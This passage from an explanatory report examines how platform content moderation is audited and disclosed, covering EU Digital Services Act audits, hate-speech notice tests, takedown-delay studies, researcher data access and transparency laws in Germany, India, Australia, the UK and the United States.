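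Outsiders have had trouble getting fuller versions of related documents. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* describes a case about X's risk assessment, a separate report in which the company analyses the dangers of its service. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had wrongly presumed the document was confidential instead of examining it.

### Yes-or-no conclusions

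Individual conclusions improved in the second round, but overall opinions stayed overwhelmingly negative. KPMG (2026), which also audits TikTok, found that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. For the same round, it counted 19 negative overall opinions, one positive (Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat).

Much of this contrast arises because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an audit covers 60 obligations and each independently has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of having none is 0.94^60, or about 2%. Counting untested obligations as negative, as BDO did, adds to the number of negative conclusions.

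Google's auditor found that it complied in all material respects with 94% of the audited obligations, but still gave each service a negative overall opinion. In its published reply, Google (2025) objected to this "binary standard" and said that a negative conclusion may concern only documentation or an isolated event. The objection is fair, but the 94% figure is not a much better measure, because a missing contact address counts as much as a failure to explain millions of removals.

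Within each obligation, a positive conclusion can cover very different levels of performance. On Article 24(5), it could apply to a platform that files every statement within an hour or to one that loses 2% of them. Auditors have access to the logs, so they could publish the share of decisions that reached the database, the median delay and the share of sampled entries with a wrong automation field. Readers could then compare platforms and years without relying on the auditor's judgment of what counts as compliance.

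### The moderation model and the controls around it

Auditors can find things that public data cannot show. FTI found that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for verified accounts and accounts with many followers. The database could not show this, because its statements do not identify users. FTI also found that when a user reports content as illegal in one country, X does not check whether it is illegal in the other countries where people can see it. People make the decisions on complaints, FTI found, and their colleagues review the cases in which X reverses its original decision.

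These findings all concern procedures. Holznagel reports that EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated in the first round of audits that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of platforms' algorithms. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended or with suitable precision, and may repeat the biases of the people who program them. Holznagel replies that such doubts are a reason to test the algorithms. The rules partly support the auditors, because they require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. The law also sets no minimum precision or recall for an auditor to measure a classifier against.

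The European Commission's rules suggest that auditors should independently reproduce accuracy figures. For a moderation model, the auditor's own reviewers would label random samples of removed and left-up posts, using the version of the platform's content rule in force on each date, and compare their results with the published figures. The regulation gives auditors broad enough access to do this. An auditor who checked only the controls would confirm that the platform's staff regularly review a sample and that a manager signs off the result, but this control could work as designed even if the staff misread the rule.

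The sampling rules also require auditors to account for relevant changes to the service during the audit period. A test of the model would therefore need samples from before and after any major change to the rules or the software. BDO wrote in its report on X that there had been no such changes in the audited systems. The audit covered ten months at a large social network, so it is more likely that BDO did not look for changes than that X made none.

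## Tests by researchers who can see the content

Statements of reasons do not identify the posts they concern, so some researchers find posts themselves, judge them against the law or the platform's rules, and record what happens to each one.

### Reporting illegal posts and waiting

The simplest test is to report a post that looks illegal and see what the platform does. The EU has organised such tests under a voluntary code on hate speech, which Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed in 2016. They promised to review most reported content within 24 hours and remove whatever turned out to be hate speech. The Commission added monitoring rounds to encourage the companies to keep that promise, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025).

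The European Commission endorsed a revised Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act in January 2025, and the first round of testing under it ran from early November to mid-December that year. Non-profit and public bodies with expertise in hate speech reported posts they believed were illegal, which the Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) calls a "mystery shopping" test. The 41 organisations, from 24 countries, sent 3,356 notices. Only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices. Platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content and reviewed 57.7% of the notices within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

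INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) breaks down more than 2,000 cases from the same round. In the table, "trusted partners" are organisations with their own reporting channel at a platform, not the trusted flaggers that regulators appoint under the Act.

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary user's report | Removed after a trusted partner's report | Ordinary reports that got a reply | Assessed within 24 hours |
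|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 62% | 67% | 82% | 77% |
| Facebook | 60% | 35% | 95% | 72% |
| X | 53% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% | 87% | 82% |
| YouTube | 27% | – | 26% | 20% |

INACH counted a post as assessed only if the platform responded. YouTube may have reviewed other posts without telling anyone, so its 20% is a minimum. INACH seems to have excluded Instagram cases that received no reply, and including them would lower Instagram's 82% to about 71%.

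Facebook and Instagram removed a smaller share of the posts that trusted partners reported than of those that ordinary users reported. The two groups of posts may have differed. If organisations used the trusted partner channel for harder cases, or for posts that had stayed up after an ordinary report, its removal rate would be lower even if Meta took those reports more seriously.

In Malta, the platforms took down no text or video in Maltese, even when the reports included translations. Organisations in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands found that X often blocked a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere. A tester in the country where the post was blocked could easily mistake this for removal.

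The removal rates also depend on which notices count. TikTok received 362 notices, of which the official results treat 241 as valid. It removed 84% of the posts reported through designated channels and 68% of those reported through ordinary ones, both higher than INACH's figures. Excluding a third of the notices probably explains much of the difference. The European Commission writes that all the tested platforms except X classed a significant share of cases as disputed or as errors. It adds that many of the errors came from using the wrong reporting channel, though the channel doesn't affect whether a post is illegal.

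In 2021, platforms reviewed 81% of 4,543 notices within 24 hours, according to eucrim's *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*. The Commission considers the later figure of 57.7% not comparable because it has since changed the method so much, so the lower figure may not mean that review slowed.

These tests can find illegal posts that a platform missed and then refused to remove. Neither the miss nor the refusal would appear in the database. The tests cannot measure how often this happens across the platform, because the organisations choose what to look for and may disagree with the platform about the law. They also cannot detect excessive removal, because a platform that deleted every reported post without reading it would get a perfect score. A fuller test would have to include reports about lawful posts.

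### Watching which posts disappear

Other researchers collect posts soon after publication, judge them and check later which ones are still online. The largest recent study of this kind is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). It uses all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter, now X, during 24 hours in September 2022. Another team had saved each tweet ten minutes after it was posted. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Three trained native speakers judged each sampled tweet against Twitter's rule on hateful conduct.

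About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 a day across the eight languages. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Those that threatened or encouraged violence were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets, and neither were those that attracted more engagement.

The researchers could not tell whether Twitter or the users themselves had removed the missing 20.4% of hateful tweets, because a deleted tweet looks the same from outside either way. Only Twitter can suspend accounts, and suspensions accounted for 8.6% of the hateful tweets, so Twitter removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of them.

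People delete their own harmless tweets too, so if Twitter had been enforcing its rule against hate, hateful tweets should have disappeared noticeably more often than harmless ones. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content, so the method can detect enforcement. But it could understate enforcement against hate if people who post hate are less likely than others to delete their own tweets.

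The study covers text from one day more than four years ago, and Twitter changed owners during the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of their findings to the old management, because excluding the accounts that the new owners reinstated made no difference. The results therefore do not contradict the recall of 0.9865 that X reported for late 2025, but repeating the test would be a good way to check that figure.

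The team also asked whether Twitter could have done better. No classifier they tried, including OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, found most of the hate without also flagging large amounts of harmless material. Newer models may do better, although even the human annotators agreed only moderately with one another. But the best conventional classifiers were useful for ranking tweets, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. Moderators who read only those top-scoring tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22.

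Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators reviewing the highest-ranked tweets soon after posting. With the number of moderators X later reported, they would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about $21 million a year for German and 7.9% of the company's global revenue for all eight languages. The researchers conclude that the hate persisted because of how Twitter allocated its resources, not because of technical limits. Their conclusion is convincing for German, but a company could reasonably call 7.9% of revenue a serious obstacle.

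A much smaller study suggests that some hateful videos also stay online on TikTok. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed 65 posts in which users had attached hateful meanings to popular sounds. Of these, 55 were still online in October and 49 in December. Posts with openly hateful text lasted about as long as those with coded references. Again, the researchers could not tell whether TikTok or the user had taken down the missing posts.

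### Lawful comments among the missing

The same method can show whether lawful posts are disappearing. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in June and July 2023. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the organisation's figures.

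| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Lawful share of those comments |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

Nearly all the comments that disappeared were lawful, but this doesn't mean that the platforms were wrong to remove them. Commenters or the people running the pages may have deleted some of the comments. Platforms also prohibit a lot of lawful material, such as spam and nudity. To identify mistakes, researchers would have to know which comments the platform removed and judge those against its terms as well as the law.

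Truong and colleagues used the table to estimate the share of content that is illegal. They call their estimate a conservative upper bound because it treats every missing comment as a potential removal by the platform. But it omits illegal comments that stayed online, so the true share could be higher. Changing the share hardly affected the results in the rest of their paper.

### How long illegal posts stay up

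A platform might not remove an illegal post until most of its audience has seen it. Truong and colleagues studied this using statements from 2024 in which platforms gave illegality as the ground. They measured the takedown delay, from the day a user posted the content to the day the platform restricted it. They excluded LinkedIn and Pinterest for lack of data. They also excluded X because its entries looked suspicious; it was still reporting no delays at all, as Shahi and colleagues found.

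To summarise each platform's delays, the researchers fitted a curve for the share of illegal posts still online after *t* days:

share still online = e^(−*t*/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average delay that the curve implies. TikTok's τ is about 6 days, so on this curve 85% of TikTok's illegal posts would still be up after one day and 31% after a week.

| Platform | Statements citing illegality | Average delay (τ) |
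|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

YouTube's average delay was almost 50 times as long as TikTok's, but 92% of YouTube's statements concerned copyright, and a rights holder may complain about a video years after it was uploaded. For hate speech, the averages were close, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. YouTube took far longer on child endangerment, averaging 88 days to TikTok's one.

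The researchers then simulated how illegal posts spread. Their model has 10,006 accounts joined by 1.8 million follower links taken from Twitter. In each step an account can post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing, and every illegal post faces the same chance of removal:

chance of removal in one step = 1 − e^(−1/τ)

One study compared 70 runs that included removal with 70 that did not. When the average delay before removal was under nine hours, removal prevented 95% to 100% of the spread. When the delay averaged one day, removal cut the number of times users saw illegal posts by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation. By this estimate, removal at the speeds of Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube achieves very little.

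The model's general result is plausible because most posts get most of their attention early, but its exact thresholds are less reliable. Its accounts see only posts shared by people they follow, whereas TikTok and YouTube mainly recommend videos from strangers. The model also assumes that platforms eventually find every illegal post. The database includes only the posts they found and chose to label illegal, which account for less than 1% of all restrictions. If platforms never find most illegal posts, removing the others faster would reduce exposure far less than the model predicts.

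Companies reported a median response to notices of under 24 hours in 2024, so most of the delay in a slow takedown probably came before anyone had noticed the post, rather than after a complaint. Truong and colleagues want statements to include the date of detection or notice, which would separate slow detection from slow decisions. They also want figures on views and reshares, because a day's delay matters much more for a popular video than for one that nobody watched.

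### Asking platforms for their own data

None of these tests can reliably show whether a person or software acted, or which version of the rule applied, but the platform's internal records may show both. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. They can ask a very large service directly for publicly accessible data. For data the public cannot see, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted" researchers.

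The public route is of limited use for studying removals, because a removed post is no longer public. Even for posts that are still up, platforms decide which formats, account types and historical records to include, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). Some refuse requests, arguing that the research is not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU (large-scale dangers such as the spread of illegal content). Some also demand to see drafts before publication, which could let them influence the findings. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) cites X's challenge to a German court decision that would force it to share data with researchers. The Commission has also fined X in a case that covered access to public data.

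The vetted route opened in late October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules in July. Researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base, but only the latter can decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for changes, and the two sides may then go to mediation. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that a platform in Ireland may also have to appeal at this stage if it thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data.

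Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Data Standoff*, note that researchers using this procedure have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform collects or stores. A researcher who wants to know why TikTok left a video up might need the video's classifier score, the moderator's notes and the internal guidance in force that day, but can only guess whether TikTok kept them. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data to help with this. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that in September 2026 Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogues as highly superficial so far.

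Two of the researchers behind that paper then tried the procedure. On the day the portal opened, they and a colleague requested TikTok data relating to Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. With those two items, they could have compared the rule that moderators apply with the published one. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026.

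Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don’t succeed* that their application failed on five of seven conditions. They had not proved their eligibility as researchers, because they sent documents in a language not official in Ireland. They had also said too little about data security, their independence from commercial interests, what they would publish, and why they needed this data from these dates. They accept much of the blame and now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure involving the whole university rather than a grant proposal. TikTok had no part in the refusal, because the request never reached the stage at which a platform responds.

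Other researchers have had no more success so far. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports that 103 of the 116 researchers who answered a survey by the Irish regulator planned to apply for data access in the first year, with an expected total of 602 applications. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports that they had approved none by mid-September.

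### Linking a statement to its post

The check that Tessa and colleagues proposed in 2025 depends on this access. It uses software to rebuild each statement from the platform's own data. The researchers suggest that regulators could use the method in audits, and that bodies overseeing codes of conduct could use it to assess signatories.

A platform may already be able to find a post from the reference it put in the statement. A vetted researcher could pick 1,000 statements at random from the database and send their references to the platform. The platform would show the researcher the posts in a secure environment, a controlled system where approved people can analyse data but not take it away. If 4% of the sampled decisions were wrong, the margin of error would be only about 1.2 percentage points either way.

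Researchers have to choose the sample, because a platform could pick its best decisions. The platform would also have to keep removed posts long enough for researchers to review them, along with the rule and internal guidance in force at the time. A sample of statements would miss decisions for which the platform never filed one, so a second sample should start from its internal records and look for the matching statements. Researchers would need a third sample, from posts that stayed up, to find violations the platform missed.

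A short code called a cryptographic fingerprint could show that the platform had not substituted a different post. When filing a statement, the platform would calculate the code from the post and a long secret random number, and publish only the code. A researcher who later received the post and the number could repeat the calculation and check that the result matched. Without the secret number, anyone could guess the wording of a short comment and test each guess against the public code.

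Truong and colleagues would go further and link statements to accounts while protecting privacy, so that researchers could count repeat offenders. A platform could do this by giving each account a random label in the database. But someone who knew when one of a user's posts was removed might be able to work out that user's label and then find every other restriction on the account. Changing the labels every few months would limit how many restrictions they could find, but researchers could then follow repeat offenders only within each period.

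## Disclosures required by other laws

The Digital Services Act requires a public record of each restriction, but most other transparency laws require much less detail. Germany, India and two American states have required companies to report periodic totals. Australia's regulator writes its own questions and can take companies to court if they don't answer. The UK is about to combine such questions with regular reports.

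### Germany: a count that depended on a form

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, was the main forerunner of the EU's reporting rules. From January 2018, social networks had to report twice a year, in German, on how they handled complaints about illegal content. They had to publish the reports on their own sites and in the Federal Gazette (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). Because the reports concerned complaints, they revealed little about automation. Networks did not have to count posts that software removed before anyone complained.

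Facebook had two channels for complaints, its ordinary reporting tool and a separate one for NetzDG. It counted only complaints made through the second, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019). Facebook's *NetzDG* (2019), published in July of that year, gives a total of 674 complaints. By comparison, Facebook took about 155,000 actions after notices of illegal content across the EU in the second half of 2025. Germany has just under a fifth of the EU's population, so a proportional share would be more than 40 times the 2019 figure. The laws and years differ, but the choice of channel probably explains much of such a large gap.

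In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million because its first report gave incomplete complaint numbers, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). Sekwenz and colleagues put the fine at €9 million, but the €2 million figure comes from the office's announcement. Facebook replied that the law was unclear, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019).

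The maximum fine was €50 million. By the end of May 2020 the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings and closed 583 of them, according to official figures published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. The law was meant to speed up the removal of illegal posts, but the office had imposed only one fine in almost two and a half years. That fine was for a misleading count and was not yet final.

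### India: monthly totals

India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require social media services with more than five million registered users in the country to publish a monthly compliance report. The report must describe the complaints the company received, what it did about them, and how many items it removed through proactive monitoring with automated tools.

India required a separate count of automated removals before the EU did, but each company counts in the unit that suits its service. Facebook counts pieces of content, while WhatsApp, which cannot read its users' encrypted messages, counts accounts. WhatsApp's first report, for mid-May to mid-June 2021, recorded about two million banned accounts, a figure that is not usefully comparable with a number of deleted posts.

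The reports also lack a figure for mistakes. The rules require companies to review their automated tools for accuracy, fairness and bias, but don't require them to publish the results. Readers could therefore mistake a rise in wrongful removals for better enforcement. A company that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. That is a plausible penalty for refusing to report, but a disproportionate one for reporting a wrong number.

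### Australia: questions that companies must answer

Australia's Online Safety Act lets its regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order a company to report on how far it meets the government's safety expectations. eSafety chooses the questions. Its 2023 notice to Twitter contained 31, most of which required a yes-or-no answer or a number, followed by an explanation. By July 2026 it had issued 27 one-off notices and eight periodic ones, according to eSafety (2026), and published eight reports.

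The periodic notices went to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp in July 2024. Every six months for two years, the recipients must answer questions about child sexual abuse, the grooming of children, and sexual extortion (threats to share a victim's intimate images). Many of the questions concern email, cloud storage and private messages, which the EU's database does not cover.

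eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025) covers mid-June to mid-December 2024. It compares how much of the child abuse material that companies dealt with was found by their own tools and how much was reported by users. The table gives a selection of the services.

| Service | Found by the company's tools | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 99% | 1% |
| Instagram | 99% | 1% |
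| Facebook | 96% | 5% |
| Threads | 84% | 16% |
| Snapchat | 67% | 33% |
| Discord | 60% | 40% |
| WhatsApp | 31% | 69% |
| Google Meet and Google Messages | None (no tools in use) | 100% |
| Apple's services | Not tracked | Not tracked |

(Facebook's figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Gmail gave users no way to report abuse material from within the service, so few user reports could lower its 99% figure. Google also did not use tools on Gmail to find known abuse videos or any new abuse material. The percentage covers only what Google found or was told about, so a service that missed most of the abuse passing through it could still score 99%. The companies also counted different things. WhatsApp counted banned accounts, and treated an account as found by its tools if no user had reported it in the previous 30 days.

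The answers about where each tool runs are more informative. Many companies use hash-matching, which turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Microsoft disclosed that Outlook checked only attachments to emails sent from North America, and that OneDrive checked files when users shared them but not while they were stored. Neither limit would be apparent from a total of Microsoft's removals.

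Because eSafety repeats its questions, it can follow each gap from one report to the next. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft extended the Outlook check to emails sent worldwide, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*. Snap's moderators cut their median time for handling a user's report of possible child abuse material from 90 minutes to 11. In the second half of the year, Google began checking for known videos on Gmail and Google Chat, and Microsoft introduced a tool to detect live abuse in Teams video calls, the only company in the series to do so. *Periodic notice Report 3* credits the notices with keeping pressure on companies. That is plausible, but some of these changes might have happened anyway, since Microsoft had already said in its first answers that it would expand the Outlook check.

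The third report also contains some evidence about how well automated systems work:

- Discord stopped using a tool that analysed the language of direct messages for signs of sexual extortion, because its signals were not accurate enough. eSafety's summary gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how bad the tool was.
- Snap warned teenagers about messages from senders who might pose a risk. In Australia, 99.64% of those who received a warning went on to view the message, and 0.30% chose the option to report or block the sender. The teenagers may have ignored good warnings, or most of the messages may have been harmless.
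- Meta began using classifiers based on large language models to look for grooming in Instagram's private messages without waiting for a user's report. The company may then act automatically or send the case to a person.
- Google Messages received no user reports of child sexual abuse anywhere in the world in those six months. Google had recently added a way to report it, but users had to complete a long and complicated web form. As with Facebook's NetzDG channel, the low count probably reflects the form more than the amount of abuse.

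### Blank, wrong and secret answers

A company cannot give a regulator data it has not kept. Apple told eSafety that it had not tracked how its services found abuse material, and was setting up a process to do so. Apple and Google also gave no numbers for their trust and safety staff, according to eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*.

Earlier answers were worse. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* reports that Google gave generic replies to specific questions in 2023 and received a formal warning. X, which had taken over Twitter's obligations in a merger, left some boxes blank. After eSafety published its findings, X admitted that its answer about detecting livestreamed abuse had been inaccurate and called the error inadvertent.

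eSafety issued X with a penalty of A$610,500. X did not pay, and argued in court that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter. It lost that argument on appeal in July 2025. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), X admitted that it had failed to answer fully, and the judge ordered it to pay A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500. The breach had lasted from 29 March to 5 May 2023, when X supplied the missing material, but the case took three years. Penalties can now reach A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued transparency reporting notices to Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite, and Steam*, which describes notices from April 2026.

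The court kept X's full answers confidential because offenders could use them to evade detection. eSafety withholds similar details from its reports and acknowledges that it has not verified every answer. The public therefore sees a regulator's summary of what companies told it. A false answer may go unnoticed unless it conflicts with something eSafety already knows or the company corrects it, as X did.

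### The UK: questions with public answers

The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies to publish a transparency report every year if their services are on a register that the regulator, Ofcom, published on 10 July 2026. A service's place on the register depends on its number of UK users and on features such as recommender systems (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). Ofcom decides what the companies' reports must contain, and it must also publish its own report on industry trends, according to its *Draft transparency guidance*.

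Companies receive a draft of their notice before the final one. The first reports are due by summer 2027, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, so the system has not yet produced evidence about automation or error. Its value will depend on what Ofcom asks. If Ofcom asked every company for the precision of its tools on the same kind of sample, the answers would be comparable, unlike the EU's figures. Tailoring each notice to the company could tell Ofcom more about individual services but would make the answers less comparable.

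### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 587 and New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act require large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they handle hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The companies must describe their policies and provide enforcement figures. New York's law covers companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. According to the statute on the New York State Senate website, the first reports, on the third quarter of 2025, were due by 1 January 2026. The statute also requires the attorney general to put all reports in a searchable public repository.

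Maynard's *New York Social Media Terms-of-Service Reports* collects all 29 filings for the second half of 2025, from companies including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit. In *New York Terms-of-Service reports*, Maynard sorts the figures into the law's five categories but warns that they are not comparable, because each company reports its own measures. The EU's early reports, which also gave company totals, had the same problem. None of the companies filing in New York gave a number for foreign political interference.

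X challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to make people or companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that California's reporting requirements probably failed strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. California then settled, agreeing to a permanent bar on enforcing those requirements, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*.

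X sued over New York's reporting provisions, which it called a carbon copy of California's. Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026, ruling that the law requires companies only "to speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026).

The two courts disagreed about what kind of speech a report is. Cronan treated it much like information about a product, whereas the Ninth Circuit did not regard it as commercial speech. Each view fits a different part of the laws. The number of posts a company removed is a fact about its service. Whether its rules cover "extremism" is harder to state neutrally, because the company must first decide what counts as extremism.

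### Does reporting push companies to remove lawful speech?

Opponents also argue that these laws give platforms a reason to remove legal posts. Most hateful or false posts are legal, so a state cannot order a platform to delete them, but it can make the platform publish how few it deletes. Officials, advertisers and campaigners can then criticise the number, and the easiest way for the company to improve it is to remove more borderline posts. People whose posts were removed would have no government order to challenge in court.

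FIRE, an American free-speech group, has made a related argument against New York's earlier Hateful Conduct Law, which requires platforms to have a policy on hateful conduct. A federal court blocked that law in 2023, finding that it forced platforms to speak about hate speech and chilled their users' speech.

Defenders usually reply that these laws do not require a company to remove anything or to accept the government's view of what is hateful. Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports that New York's highest court took this position on the Hateful Conduct Law in June 2026, finding that companies need not adopt the state's definition. The federal case continues.

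That reply addresses legal compulsion better than informal pressure. Australia's regulator, eSafety, says openly that it uses reports to press companies to do more. When Discord dropped its inaccurate language tool, eSafety criticised the company for not committing to improve or reintroduce it. Sexual extortion is a crime, but a tool that detects it badly will also flag lawful conversations. This is evidence of pressure to detect more, but it doesn't show that lawful posts were removed. Companies can also resist such pressure. Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025, when EU law already required it to report its removals.

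The risk depends partly on which numbers a law requires. If a company publishes only its removals, as in India, critics can easily attack it for removing too little but have no figures to show that it removed too much. Counts of wrongful removals and successful appeals would give them such figures.

### What questions found that regular reports did not

By questioning companies, Australia's eSafety regulator has obtained facts that standing reports did not provide, mainly about where software operates and where it doesn't. For example, it learned about the limits on Outlook's scanning and Discord's decision to abandon a tool. A database of restrictions could not include either fact, because it has no entries for checks that were never run. But eSafety has obtained very little on how often automated systems are wrong. Despite their faults, the EU's reports cover this better, with figures for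 precision, recall and reversals. eSafety could ask for the same figures and the samples used to calculate them.

The table compares the laws. The penalties are the maximums.

| Law | Unit of disclosure | Automation data | Error data | Who can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Each restriction, plus periodic totals | Two fields per decision, plus totals | Precision, recall, accuracy and reversals | Regulators, auditors and approved researchers | 6% of worldwide turnover |
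| Germany, NetzDG as of 2018 | Six-monthly totals of complaints | None | None | Federal Office of Justice | €50 million |
| India, 2021 rules | Monthly totals of complaints and removals | Number of items removed through automated monitoring | None | The government | Loss of protection from liability for users' posts |
| Australia, Online Safety Act | Answers to eSafety's questions | Which tools run where, and what share of material they find | Occasional remarks | eSafety | A$825,000 a day |
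| UK, Online Safety Act | Yearly report with contents set by Ofcom | If Ofcom requests it | If Ofcom requests it | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| New York, Stop Hiding Hate Act | Six-monthly report on policies and enforcement | How the company flagged and acted on content | Appeals and reversals | Attorney general | $15,000 per violation per day |
| California, AB 587 | Six-monthly report, no longer enforceable | Much the same as New York's | Much the same as New York's | Attorney general, before the settlement | None now for the blocked reports |

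## What regulators can demand and what their cases have established

The European Commission can demand internal records that the public never sees, and it can fine very large services that break the Digital Services Act. By 6 November 2026 it had fined three companies (X, Temu and AliExpress), but none of them for false or missing statements of reasons or transparency reports. Its cases have dealt mainly with how companies assess risks, design their services and give researchers access to data.

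### What the Commission can obtain

An investigation often starts with a request for information, a list of written questions with a deadline. A company that answers inaccurately or incompletely may face a penalty under Article 74(2), according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*. The Commission can also interview people, inspect premises and impose temporary measures during a case, according to NYU's *Digital Services Act Decoded #1*.

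The powers most relevant to automated moderation are in Article 72, which Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025) reproduces. The Commission can order a very large service to provide access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep documents. Under Article 69, officials can bring auditors, outside experts and national regulators to an inspection (Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*).

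Orders to retain documents matter because platforms keep changing their rules and software. Once a company has deleted an old classifier or version of its guidance for moderators, nobody can check how that classifier or guidance would have applied to a particular post. The European Commission's list of its actions against very large services includes a retention order to TikTok in December 2024, in connection with Romania's elections, and one to X in January 2025. The Commission also requested access to X's APIs, the interfaces through which software can query a service, on the same day as its order to X. With that access, officials could collect data themselves instead of relying on X's answers.

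If an investigation confirms the Commission's preliminary findings, the Commission can fine the company and order changes. The company can also offer commitments before a final decision, which the law professor Peers describes as in effect a settlement. The Commission then makes the commitments legally binding and imposes no fine, so the public may never get a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

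Outsiders learn little about the evidence while an investigation is ongoing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote in *Parliamentary question* (2025) that the Commission cannot comment on the findings of ongoing investigations because they are confidential. Tech Policy Press' *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement* discusses how few public legal documents describe the methods and sources of these investigations.

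### National coordinators and resources

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the Act. Coordinators can demand information from companies based in their country and inspect their premises, or ask a court to order an inspection. They can also demand information from the firms that audit those companies, according to Prighter. Ireland's coordinator could therefore ask BDO, X's auditor, how many user notices it examined, a number missing from the published audit.

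Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties of very large services, which include the six-monthly reports under Article 42. For duties that also apply to other platforms, such as filing statements of reasons, the coordinator in the platform's home country can act if the Commission has not opened proceedings. Ireland is home to seven of the eight large social networks whose statements researchers have studied most, and the Netherlands is home to the other, Snapchat. If the Commission doesn't pursue missing statements from these networks, the task falls largely to Ireland's regulator.

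The Commission hired 51 people to work on the Act in 2024, sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine formal proceedings, according to Euronews (2025). Platforms now file about 21 million statements a day in the database, too many for the Commission's staff to read. The staff would need software to find suspicious patterns and would then have to request the records behind them.

Very large services pay an annual fee that covers this supervision, including the cost of running the database. The Act bases the fee on each service's number of users and caps it at 0.05% of the company's worldwide annual net income. By March 2025, Meta, TikTok and Google had filed five court cases over the fees.

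### Five cases and their outcomes

The table shows the main outcomes for five companies. Some of them face other investigations that are still open.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Outcome | What the outcome concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
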